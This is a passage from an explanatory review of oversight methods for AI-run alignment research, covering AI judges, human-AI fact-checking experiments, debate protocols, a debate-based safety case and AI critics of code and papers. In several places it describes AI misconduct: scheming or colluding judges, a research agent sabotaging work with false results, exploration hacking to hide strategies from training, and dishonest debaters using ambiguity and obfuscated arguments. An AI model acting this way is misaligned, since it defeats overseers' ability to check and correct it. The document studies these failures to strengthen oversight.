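This saves human time only if the judge is less confident when it is likely to be wrong. Shah and colleagues describe language models as "spotty" at reporting their uncertainty. If the judge was trained on the same literature as the agent and learned the same false assumption, it will be confident, and no person will review the paper.

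The judge could also be misaligned. One precaution is to have the previous generation of AI, which the developer has already aligned, judge the new one. This resembles the chain of agents that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. Another is to slightly alter real outputs so that they contain a known failure, and see whether the judge flags them. To let a particular kind of bad behaviour through, a colluding judge would have to ignore it almost every time, since catching even half the cases would probably be enough to train the behaviour away. That makes such a judge easier to expose, but only for failures that the testers know how to construct.

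All these methods ultimately depend on a person answering a supposedly easy question. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions, for example by preferring longer answers or ones that match their own views. They suggest modelling the biases and correcting for them, but researchers can measure a bias only on questions with known answers. Carlsmith's proposed experiments have the same limit. DeepMind also has no settled way to handle conclusions that an AI system draws from statistical patterns it can't put into words, although by DeepMind's own standard overseers should take those reasons into account too.

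### Experiments with human and AI fact-checkers

The plan emphasizes combining people and AI systems with different strengths, which DeepMind calls human-AI complementarity. Sophie Bridgers, Rishub Jain and colleagues had described DeepMind's work on it in a December 2024 post. The main experiments, which test it on fact-checking, are in a later paper by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025).

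Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from responses by Gemini, DeepMind's model, to users' prompts. High-quality human raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The AI rater assessed each sentence 50 times, each time splitting it into separate claims, searching the web, picking out quotations, and giving a verdict with its reasoning. After discarding badly formatted attempts, the researchers took the most common verdict as the answer and the share of attempts that agreed with it as the AI rater's confidence.

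The human raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. They had passed a filter for general competence but weren't professional fact-checkers. In the first round, 475 people rated sentences without AI help.

Jain and colleagues then combined the two by keeping the AI rater's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and using the human raters' majority vote otherwise. The human vote decided only 280 of the 1,918 sentences. On those 280, the human majority was right about 71.3% of the time and the AI rater about 60.5%, so using the human vote there raised overall accuracy.

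| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| Individual people without AI help | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of people without AI help | 80.6% |
| AI rater alone | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with unaided people deciding low-confidence cases | 89.3% |
| AI rater, with people shown AI-gathered evidence deciding low-confidence cases | 91.3% |

The gain from 87.7% to 89.3% was statistically significant, but Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold because it worked well on these same sentences. They had no separate set for choosing it, so the gain might be smaller on new material.

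Ten versions of the experiment tested which kind of AI help works best, each with a separate group of people, averaging 72 per group. One group worked unaided. The others saw different parts of the AI rater's output, such as its search results, reasoning, verdict or confidence. On the 280 difficult sentences, the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy was showing search results and selected quotations without the AI rater's reasoning or verdict.

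People who saw the AI rater's reasoning and verdict as well as the evidence were about 85% accurate when the rater was right, but significantly less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong. People who saw only the evidence were 79.3% accurate when the rater was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided people, and did no worse than unaided people when it was wrong.

For the lie detector paper, this would favour a critic that shows the reviewer the repeated instruction in the test data and leaves out its opinion of the paper. Jain and colleagues didn't test that. Reading two quotations is much easier than reading an experiment's code, and a reviewer who doesn't know the field might need some explanation.

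They also tried a simple form of debate, showing people one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. This neither helped nor misled people. The result is weak evidence against debate as DeepMind intends it, because nobody had trained the AI to argue both sides, and people had twice as much text to read as in the next longest version.

The best result, 91.3%, came from a further round in which 264 people saw the evidence-only version. People from the earlier rounds could take part, so some had practice. When Jain and colleagues later retested the pool, unaided individuals had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Combining the AI rater with these practised people gave 90.3%, and showing them the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that much of the apparent benefit of the evidence may therefore have come from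 practice. Showing these people the AI rater's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them significantly less accurate than giving them no help.

Practice helps in fact-checking because a rater can check dozens of similar sentences in a session. Alignment researchers who review overall safety assessments would see very few and rarely find out whether they had been right.

### The errors that nobody looked at

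The published percentages imply that the AI rater was wrong about roughly 236 of the 1,918 sentences. About 111 of these errors were among the 280 sentences that people decided. The other 125 or so were in sentences where the AI rater was fairly confident and its verdict stood, so even if people had judged all 280 perfectly, overall accuracy would have been only 93.5%. In the best version of the system, about three quarters of the remaining errors were in sentences that people did not decide.

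For fact-checking, that may be an acceptable tradeoff. In automated research, confident errors are the most worrying, because other agents would build on them. A developer could also send a random sample of confident verdicts to people, which would at least measure how many are wrong. This check would miss errors that people make too.

The experiments also differ greatly from the situation the plan addresses. The AI rater was more accurate than the people recruited online, but DeepMind still had human labels that it trusted more than either. No AI system was trying to deceive anyone. Raters judged each sentence separately, so nobody had to combine many uncertain findings into one conclusion. The results are good evidence that people can improve on a more accurate AI system when their errors differ from its errors, but they don't test whether people can oversee a system whose work no expert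 could check unaided. Jain and colleagues expect such research to get harder as AI improves, because trustworthy labels will be harder to collect.

Even this modest gain may not carry over easily. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested the same idea on a wider range of tasks and found that combining human and AI judgements improved accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over AI alone. People were right and the AI was wrong on just 8.9% of items, so a perfect method of choosing between them could have gained at most 8.9 points.

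Both numbers matter for reviewing research. The 8.9% depends on how much people's errors differ from the AI's, and it will shrink as AI improves unless people, or the help they get, improve too. The 0.4 points also depend on knowing whom to believe in each case. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), which builds on both studies, identifies the same two requirements: people and AI must make different errors, and there must be a way to exploit the difference.

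Jain and colleagues accept that if AI alone consistently did better than people and AI together, there would be little reason to keep people involved in most decisions. They make an exception where trust is at issue, because a scheming AI rater could sabotage its ratings, and its accuracy on ordinary questions wouldn't reveal this. A developer who wants to know whether its next model is scheming therefore has a reason to keep human reviewers even if they are less accurate on average.

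## Debate as a check on research claims

Google DeepMind planned to concentrate on debate because of its theoretical properties. Irving and colleagues introduced the theory in 2018, proposing a game in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a human judge picks the winner.

Developers would train the debaters on many such games, most of them judged by a model that predicts the human judge's verdicts. If telling the truth is the best strategy, developers can later ask a debater a question and accept its opening answer without running the debate.

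The full case for a claim is a tree of reasons, each resting on further reasons. A debate follows only one branch, down to a statement simple enough for the judge to check. A debater who abandons one line of argument for another loses. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where an amateur can't evaluate the moves of two professionals but can watch them play one game and see who wins.

### The theorem and its assumption

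For their main theoretical result, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means that its running time stays manageable as questions get longer. Such a program can answer questions in the class P on its own, and questions in the class NP if an AI system gives it solutions to check. With two debaters who play optimally, it can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

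Counting prime numbers shows how debate works. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 10^100, which no judge could count. She must also say how many are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the halves must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 332 rounds, only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

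The result assumes optimal play, so Bob must always know which half contains the error, however much computation that takes. Irving and colleagues described the complexity results as analogies and left it to experiments to show whether debate works with human judges.

### One research claim, taken apart

Suppose an AI agent reports that a new training method reduces deception. In this invented example, the model lied on 100 of 500 test prompts (20%) before the training and on 40 (8%) afterwards. One debater defends the report and another attacks it. The conclusion depends on four sub-claims.

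Suppose the defender says that none of the test prompts appeared in the training data. The opponent names a prompt that did and the file that contains it. The judge searches the file and settles the point in a minute.

The agent compared the trained model with the original as a baseline. The opponent argues that any additional training might have had the same effect. The judge can confirm from the logs that the agent never trained a comparison model on ordinary data. The importance of this omission is partly a matter of opinion, but a further experiment would settle it.

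**Statistics.** If the 500 prompts are independent, the drop of 12 percentage points has a margin of error of about 4 points. The opponent points out that the prompts cover only 50 scenarios, each worded in ten ways. If all ten wordings of a scenario always give the same result, the margin grows to about 13 points and the drop could be due to chance. The judge can count the scenarios, and a program can calculate how similar the results are within each scenario.

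The agent interprets its results to mean that the model has become more honest. The opponent replies that the model may instead have learned to tell lies that the automated grader misses, and quotes an answer that the grader passed even though it contradicts a document in the prompt. The judge can confirm that one lie, but not how many others there are. If the agent also claims that the method will work on a more capable model, the judge cannot settle the dispute by checking a file or calculation. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this kind of fuzzy judgement, and the judge may just choose the debater who sounds more plausible.

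Debate would be useful if a research report had a bad baseline, because the opponent would attack the baseline and win. But if the data, baseline and statistics are sound, an opponent who wants to win will attack the interpretation, where the judge is least reliable. As agents get better at running experiments, more debates may be about interpretation.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests of the debate game in which human debaters argued about physics questions before human judges. Dishonest debaters found several ways to cheat, such as making an ambiguous statement and later choosing whichever meaning was convenient. The researchers countered this with cross-examination, in which the opponent can question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate continued.

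They found no fix for obfuscated arguments, where both debaters know that an argument is flawed but neither can find the flaw. Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a very large number known not to be prime, although nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors and splits this into two sub-claims, that there are none below some number X and that there are none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false, but would have to factor the number to say which.

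The dishonest debater can also say that the honest debater's proof contains an error somewhere. The judge then sees a long argument and two debaters who disagree about how likely it is to contain a mistake. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate, because the two arguments look so different. But as far as they could tell, a debater could construct a dishonest argument that looked like an honest one for every physics question they studied.

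The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue for it, then repeat the process. Eventually they are either defending something true or have collected many false claims to build on.

The same could happen with the deception result. Suppose a debater claims that none of 10,000 transcripts contains a lie, and splits this into claims about smaller and smaller batches. The opponent may have good statistical reasons to think the model still lies occasionally, but be unable to say which transcripts contain the lies. If there is only one lie, a judge who reads a random transcript has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing it.

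Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can support only arguments small enough to search for a flaw and arguments robust enough to be wrong only if they contain many flaws. They thought many important decisions couldn't be justified by either kind.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) offered an earlier response in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. In their version of debate, the honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation even if the dishonest one uses vastly more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

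Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to following a single branch but gave the debaters different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover splits the claim into sub-claims, and the estimator assigns probabilities to them.
3. The prover picks a sub-claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
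4. They repeat this until the sub-claim is simple enough for the human judge, whose answer they compare with the estimate.

The prover earns points by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. In each round, the protocol also checks whether the new probabilities agree with the estimator's earlier probability.

Here the prover has to find a mistake in the estimates, whereas in the original game the opponent had to find the flaw. Suppose a false claim splits into 100 sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. The estimator can give each sub-claim a 99% chance of being true and still give the whole claim a 0% chance, because it can tell that one of them is false. The prover could earn much only by picking out the false sub-claim, since the estimate for any other is off by only one percentage point.

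An honest prover must also be able to win with a true claim, and for this the theorem needs two conditions. The first is provability, which means that the prover can correctly answer every sub-claim its argument might lead to. The second is stability, which means that small doubts about the sub-claims produce only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each sub-claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, then

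probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

where a small ρ means a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. With 60 studies, 40 are favourable, and ten of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, there is at most a 4% chance of losing the majority, even if the errors are related, so ρ is 4. A proof with 40 steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 40, and the same 1% doubts could add up to a 40% doubt about the conclusion.

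If the prover can't find a stable way to split a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim. Instability therefore makes the method less useful, but it doesn't help a dishonest prover.

Research conclusions supported by many experiments may well be stable. In the deception example, provability is harder to satisfy than stability, because the prover may not know whether the training method will work on a more capable model. The estimator gives joint probabilities, so in principle it can account for correlated evidence, but only among the sub-claims it evaluates together.

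The number of sub-claims in each split, q, has to be small because the theorem's limit on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3q). The factor is 512 for three sub-claims and more than a billion for ten, so the prover would have to split a claim with 100 parts in stages.

The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. Its construction uses the true answers at every step, which nobody would have in practice, so developers would have to hope that training finds such an estimator. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so the verdict in any particular debate could still be wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their main theorem after finding a mistake in how an earlier preprint defined stability.

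### A safety case for an AI research agent

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and two colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute asked what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Three of the four later wrote the 2026 paper with Bowkis. The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results.

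The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, and it spends perhaps 12 hours on work that would take people one or two weeks, then returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. A second copy of the system, which can't run code, helps people plan the research.

The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
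2. An agent that plays the game well is mostly honest, which here means that it gives correct answers.
3. It stays about as honest during use, because the developer keeps debating its actions and retraining it on the results.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

The first claim is the weakest in the sketch. An agent could avoid trying strategies that training would reward, so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. For instance, it might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. One proposed test is to hold one debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the fixed debater's score hardly falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to get a reliable guarantee against exploration hacking, and call this "a major gap".

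The second claim matters more for agents that make honest mistakes. It requires human judges who make no large systematic errors, which Buhl and colleagues expect to be one of the hardest parts to establish. They also worry that research taste may be hard to defend with step-by-step arguments.

Before anyone uses a paper, a version of the model trained as a checker would debate it several times, and the paper would have to pass every debate. This works well against random errors. If a single debate wrongly passed a false paper 20% of the time and the debates were independent, five debates would all pass it only about 0.03% of the time. But if the judges share a false assumption with the agent, the paper could pass all five. According to the sketch, debate may also miss statements that are true but misleading.

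The fourth claim depends on how the developer uses the research. Buhl and colleagues argue that sabotage would take several bad actions and the agent has few chances to coordinate them before the reset. Their argument is plausible for a paper on making a model run faster. But if a developer uses a paper to decide whether its next model is safe, a single wrong conclusion could cause serious harm.

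Buhl and colleagues say the argument isn't strong with current techniques, and offer it mainly to identify what research is missing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for departing from practice in safety-critical industries. In those industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas much of the AI work is meant to justify deploying a system that already exists.

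### The experiments of 2018 and 2024

Irving and colleagues ran one small experiment in 2018. Two AI debaters argued about which digit an image showed by revealing single pixels to an image classifier acting as judge. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% without the debate to 88.9% with it.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of debate in natural language. The debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judges never saw the story, but a tool showed them which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. For comparison, other judges had a "consultant", a single AI that argued for the wrong answer half the time.

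| What the judge had | Accuracy of AI judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two possible answers | 48% | 60% |
| A consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the AI systems more persuasive by having them write several arguments and keep the most convincing one. AI judges then became more accurate with debaters and less accurate with consultants. This is good evidence that truth has an advantage in debate, at least when the judge can trust the quotations.

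Much of the benefit may have come from the debaters finding passages that the judge couldn't see. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore included tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, such as mathematics and logic. It used nine tasks with 128 questions each. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and four models, from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5, served as judges.

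Debate beat consultancy on every task, but it did not always beat a judge answering alone. On text questions with no hidden information, debate made GPT-3.5 a significantly more accurate judge, made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate. On questions about a hidden article, debate usually helped, but judges did best when they could read the article themselves.

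Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the AI chose which answer to argue for. Judges caught wrong answers much more often in a debate than with a consultant, but were somewhat less likely to accept correct ones. This may be a good trade-off for checking research, since other agents could build on a false result.

### Newer results

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the second AI decide whether to agree with the first. Their tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and the judge was always a weaker model than the debaters. They scored judges on how well they recognised both correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that approved everything would score low.

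Under the main prompts, debate improved this score by about 14 to 16 percentage points over consultancy in three of the five pairings, including Claude Opus 4.5 judging Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the gain came from judges rejecting wrong answers. Debate had no significant effect in the other two pairings.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's points. In the two of five critic-judge pairings where debate gave no gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on debate. A single critique, with no further exchange, gave nearly all of the benefit.

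A 2025 study by Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in ability between overseer and system, but success rates in all four games fell as the overseen system became stronger.

Competition between debaters may not suit every judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which two AI consultants work through their disagreement step by step and try to reach a consensus. This format beat debate by an average of 6.3% with the weakest judge, but did worse by 3.7% and 2.8% with two stronger ones. Consensus would be risky in automated research if the two consultants were copies of one model with the same blind spot.

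*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) comes closest to testing debate on real research claims. It used debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries that take specialist knowledge to judge, and it includes five experiments with 507 people in total and more than 40 experiments with AI judges. Debate helped people correct their judgements, but the results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%.

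Neither change is strong evidence. The first was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044) and the second was not (p = 0.068). Even if debate had no effect, about two in 40 experiments would reach significance by chance. The human results are more encouraging for automated research because they involve scientific claims rather than stories or puzzles, but they cover ten discoveries whose answers the experimenters already knew.

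No judge in these experiments had to decide what a new alignment result implies or whether a safety assessment is sound. Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates to find out how reliable human judges are. In mathematics, researchers could compare the judges' verdicts with the right answers. On questions whose answers nobody can verify, they could look for known biases and check that the verdicts seem reasonable, but unknown biases could remain.

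## AI critics and reviewers of AI-written code and papers

Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit of a debate. A critique is also simpler to produce, because one model reads the work and lists its faults without anyone having to repeat the experiment. OpenAI began training such critics on summaries and code, and later studies tested AI reviewers on scientific papers.

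### How OpenAI trained its first critics

OpenAI's first critic was a model that criticised its own summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained it to imitate labellers who summarised one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and criticised summaries written by a model. In one example, a summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

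To test the critic, labellers wrote misleading summaries, each with a subtle flaw that they recorded. Other labellers looking for faults found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the criticisms written with the model's help valid, compared with 73% of those written without it, so the help did not noticeably lower the quality of the criticisms.

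McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to code and used planted flaws for training as well as testing. They trained their critic, a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT, as follows:

1. A contractor added a subtle bug to code that ChatGPT had written, and described it as if they had caught it in a code review. Contractors were also supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
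2. The same contractor rated several critiques of the altered code. The ratings covered whether a critique caught the planted bug, missed other serious problems, invented problems or complained about trivial ones.
3. OpenAI trained the critic with RLHF, using a second model that predicted the overall ratings.

A planted bug gives raters one thing a good critique should mention. Without a planted bug, raters often disagreed about which critique was better, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

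CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than human contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes reviewing each example. For natural bugs that an earlier reviewer had already found, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. OpenAI could have found better reviewers than these contractors. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they sometimes didn't know the relevant software library.

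CriticGPT did not significantly help people judge solutions to hard programming-competition problems. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions was correct, and couldn't run the code. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce correct solutions, while the critic had one attempt at each critique. McAleese and colleagues suspect this imbalance caused the failure. The same could happen in automated research if agents select their best result from hundreds of runs and a critic reads it once.

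### Bugs found and bugs invented

The more claims a critic makes, the more real bugs it finds and the more it invents. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of:

predicted rating + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more false claims. CriticGPT's developers didn't know which balance would help human raters most. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

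CriticGPT mostly read short pieces of code and couldn't run them or look at the rest of the program. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, that can do both. These abilities helped it find more critical bugs and raise fewer false alarms. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every change inside the company.

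Trębacz and colleagues deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs, because engineers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. They wanted its comments to maximise:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment is then worth making if the reviewer is at least 29% sure of a bug that would waste an hour, or at least 2% sure of one that would waste 1,000 minutes. A mistake in an overall safety assessment could do far more harm, so a reviewer tuned for everyday engineering would probably not report some possible flaws that a safety team should hear about. OpenAI already tunes its automated checks differently for training, accepting more false alarms to catch more mistakes.

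### Errors in research papers

Researchers have also used planted errors to test AI reviewers of papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, put 357 errors into 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested twelve reviewing systems. The errors ranged from typos and flipped signs to misquoted sources and abstracts that contradicted the paper. The table gives the percentage of the astrophysics errors that each of five systems caught. Skepthical, the team's own system, combines models from three companies with programs that check calculations, and it must read the papers that an author cites.

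| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1 | 57.8 | 45.2 | 35.6 | 37.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9 | 79.1 | 55.0 | 58.1 | 53.3 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7 with tools) | 26.7 | 91.1 | 71.4 | 55.6 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18.2 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 61.3 |
| Skepthical | 46.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 82.2 | 70.6 |

On the machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 caught 81.1% of the errors and Skepthical 76.7%, not a significant difference. Most systems had a false-positive rate below 10% on unaltered papers. The choice of model mattered most. With a one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%.

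These are good results, but they involved errors that a reviewer could locate and check. An earlier benchmark, *FLAWS* (2025), used 713 pairs of papers and errors, with each error undermining one of the paper's main claims. GPT-5, the best model tested, identified only 39.1% of the errors, even with ten guesses per paper. Newer models may do better, but these errors may also be harder to find.

Omissions can be especially hard to notice. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set of errors was so easy that AI models immediately reached the top of the scale. Making good errors required deleting text as well as adding mistakes. In alignment research, a missing baseline can be hard to notice because every sentence in the paper can still be true.

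Reviewers of real papers have to decide what is wrong, unlike in tests with planted errors, where the answers are known. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) therefore had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from three AI agents, which could also read the submitted code and run commands.

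| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI agents were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but more of their correct criticisms were important. The comparison may favour the agents, because they could make at most five criticisms per paper and so had reason to leave out minor ones, while the human reviewers had no limit. Together, the three agents raised 46.3% of the human reviewers' criticisms. No human reviewer raised about a quarter of the agents' criticisms, and most of those were correct.

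The scientists praised the agents for reading code, which one scientist said would take too long to do regularly. They also noted 37 cases where an agent said something was missing that was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of air pollution for not correcting a known bias, although the paper included an equation for the correction. More often, an agent applied a general standard too strictly because it didn't know what was normal in the field. A specialist can quickly dismiss such complaints, but someone who relies on the critic because they lack expertise may not be able to.

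### Scores and persuasive writing

AI reviewers are less reliable when they reduce a paper to a score. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), people gave papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, an average of 4.3. GPT gave them 6.8, and Llama and Qwen each gave 7.9. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared 9,000 human-written and 9,000 AI-written reviews from the same conference and found a much smaller gap, with average scores of 4.13 from the human-written reviews and 4.43 from the AI-written ones. People submitted those AI-written reviews and may have chosen or adjusted the scores themselves.

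Instructions and calibration can also change how generous a model is. At Agents4Science, a venue for papers by AI authors, the organisers tuned three AI reviewers to match human scores on past ICLR papers. GPT-5 then gave submissions an average score of 2.30, well below the average of 4.0 across the reviewers that a paper needed to advance. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports that the reviewers agreed only moderately on which papers were better, with an average correlation of 0.48 between their scores.

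A bias towards AI-written work would be a bigger problem for automated research than general leniency, which a developer could offset by raising the pass mark. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), several kinds of AI reviewer scored AI-written papers higher than human-written ones. People checked the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps and preferred the human paper in 56.7% of cases and the AI paper in 33.3%. This is a small sample of the most extreme pairs, so it doesn't show how often AI reviewers favour the worse paper.

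Good presentation can also mislead AI reviewers. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng et al., 2025) found that older models often gave passing scores to persuasive papers with invented results, even after raising doubts about the papers' integrity. A developer should therefore act on those doubts directly rather than rely on the score to reflect them.

### When the author and the critic are the same model

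A model may find faults in its own work when its only task is to look for them. Saunders and colleagues tested this by having one model write summaries and then critique them. Labellers found faults in 54% of the summaries without help and in 78% with the model's critiques. Larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, although those summaries were harder to fault.

Saunders and colleagues also compared models' ability to detect flaws in answers with their ability to explain them. They found no clear sign that explanation was catching up with detection as models grew, and concluded that models may detect flaws that they don't mention. McAleese and colleagues made a similar comparison using classifiers they had trained to recognise altered code. Critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time in the cases where the best classifier was most confidently wrong, so a classifier's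 verdict is a poor guide to what a critic could find.

Codex provides newer evidence, since the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. Authors changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% for human-written changes. The reviewer also found a larger share of known bugs in human-written code than in Codex's, and its performance fell faster on Codex's code when it had less computation. Trębacz and colleagues still judged it similarly effective on both.

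The difference could come from shared blind spots, or Codex's bugs could be harder to find. The test of known bugs can't settle this, because it used bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The test would therefore have left out any bug that every version of the model overlooks.

Using a different model as the critic may help. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* reports that the errors different models can catch are surprisingly uncorrelated. If two critics each catch 60% of errors, 16% get past both when their misses are unrelated, compared with 40% when they miss the same errors.

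Kim and colleagues' results look less encouraging. When they paired each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another, 21% of the AI pairs made the same point, compared with about 3% of the human pairs. These percentages exaggerate the difference, because human reviews contained about twice as many criticisms and so produced many more pairs that could not match. Based on the average number of criticisms per review, each AI agent's criticism had roughly 0.9 matches in another agent's review, and each human's criticism had about 0.3 in another person's.

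That is still a threefold difference, but two good reviewers should agree about a paper's most serious faults, so their agreement does not show that they miss the same things. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would collect mistakes that one model had made in its own research and check whether that model, a closely related one and an unrelated one of similar ability could find them.

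### What a critique can establish about a research claim

A critique can show that a claim doesn't follow from a paper's evidence. As with the software bugs in Leike's example, a person can confirm the fault once the critic has pointed it out, even if the critic is unreliable or biased against the paper.

A review is harder to interpret when the critic finds nothing. Suppose 30% of a laboratory's papers have a serious flaw and the critic never raises a false alarm. If the critic catches 40% of the flawed papers, about 20% of those it passes are still flawed, compared with about 8% if it catches 80%. A laboratory can estimate the detection rate for wrong calculations by planting some, but it can't plant a mistaken interpretation that its own researchers share. *Tampered ML* (2026) comes closer to testing scientific judgement by asking models which of two closely matched experiment designs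 is sounder.

A critic that reads only the paper can't establish that the reported numbers came from the experiment. Checking the code and logs can reveal some discrepancies, but someone has to rerun the experiment to find out whether the result replicates.

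## Replication and independent review of AI-run experiments

Suppose an AI agent reports that a new training method raises a chatbot's score on an honesty test from 70% to 78%. A laboratory can check this result in four ways besides having an AI critic read the paper.

The easiest way to check an AI-run experiment is to run the agent's code again on a clean machine. This would expose a reported figure that the code doesn't produce, such as one left over from an earlier version of the experiment. It would miss a bug that affects every run. For example, if some of the test questions had leaked into the training data, the second run would give the same inflated score.

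A laboratory can also repeat the experiment with new test questions and new random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices during training. If the first run was lucky, the improvement will shrink or disappear. But if the automated grader counts evasive answers as honest, it will do so again in the new run.

To rebuild the method, someone who has never seen the original code writes new code using only the paper's description. A second programmer is unlikely to make the same coding mistake, so a bug or an undocumented step in the original should show up as a different result. A design flaw won't show up this way, because the rebuilt experiment follows the same design. For example, if the paper specifies a lenient grader, the rebuilt experiment will use it too.

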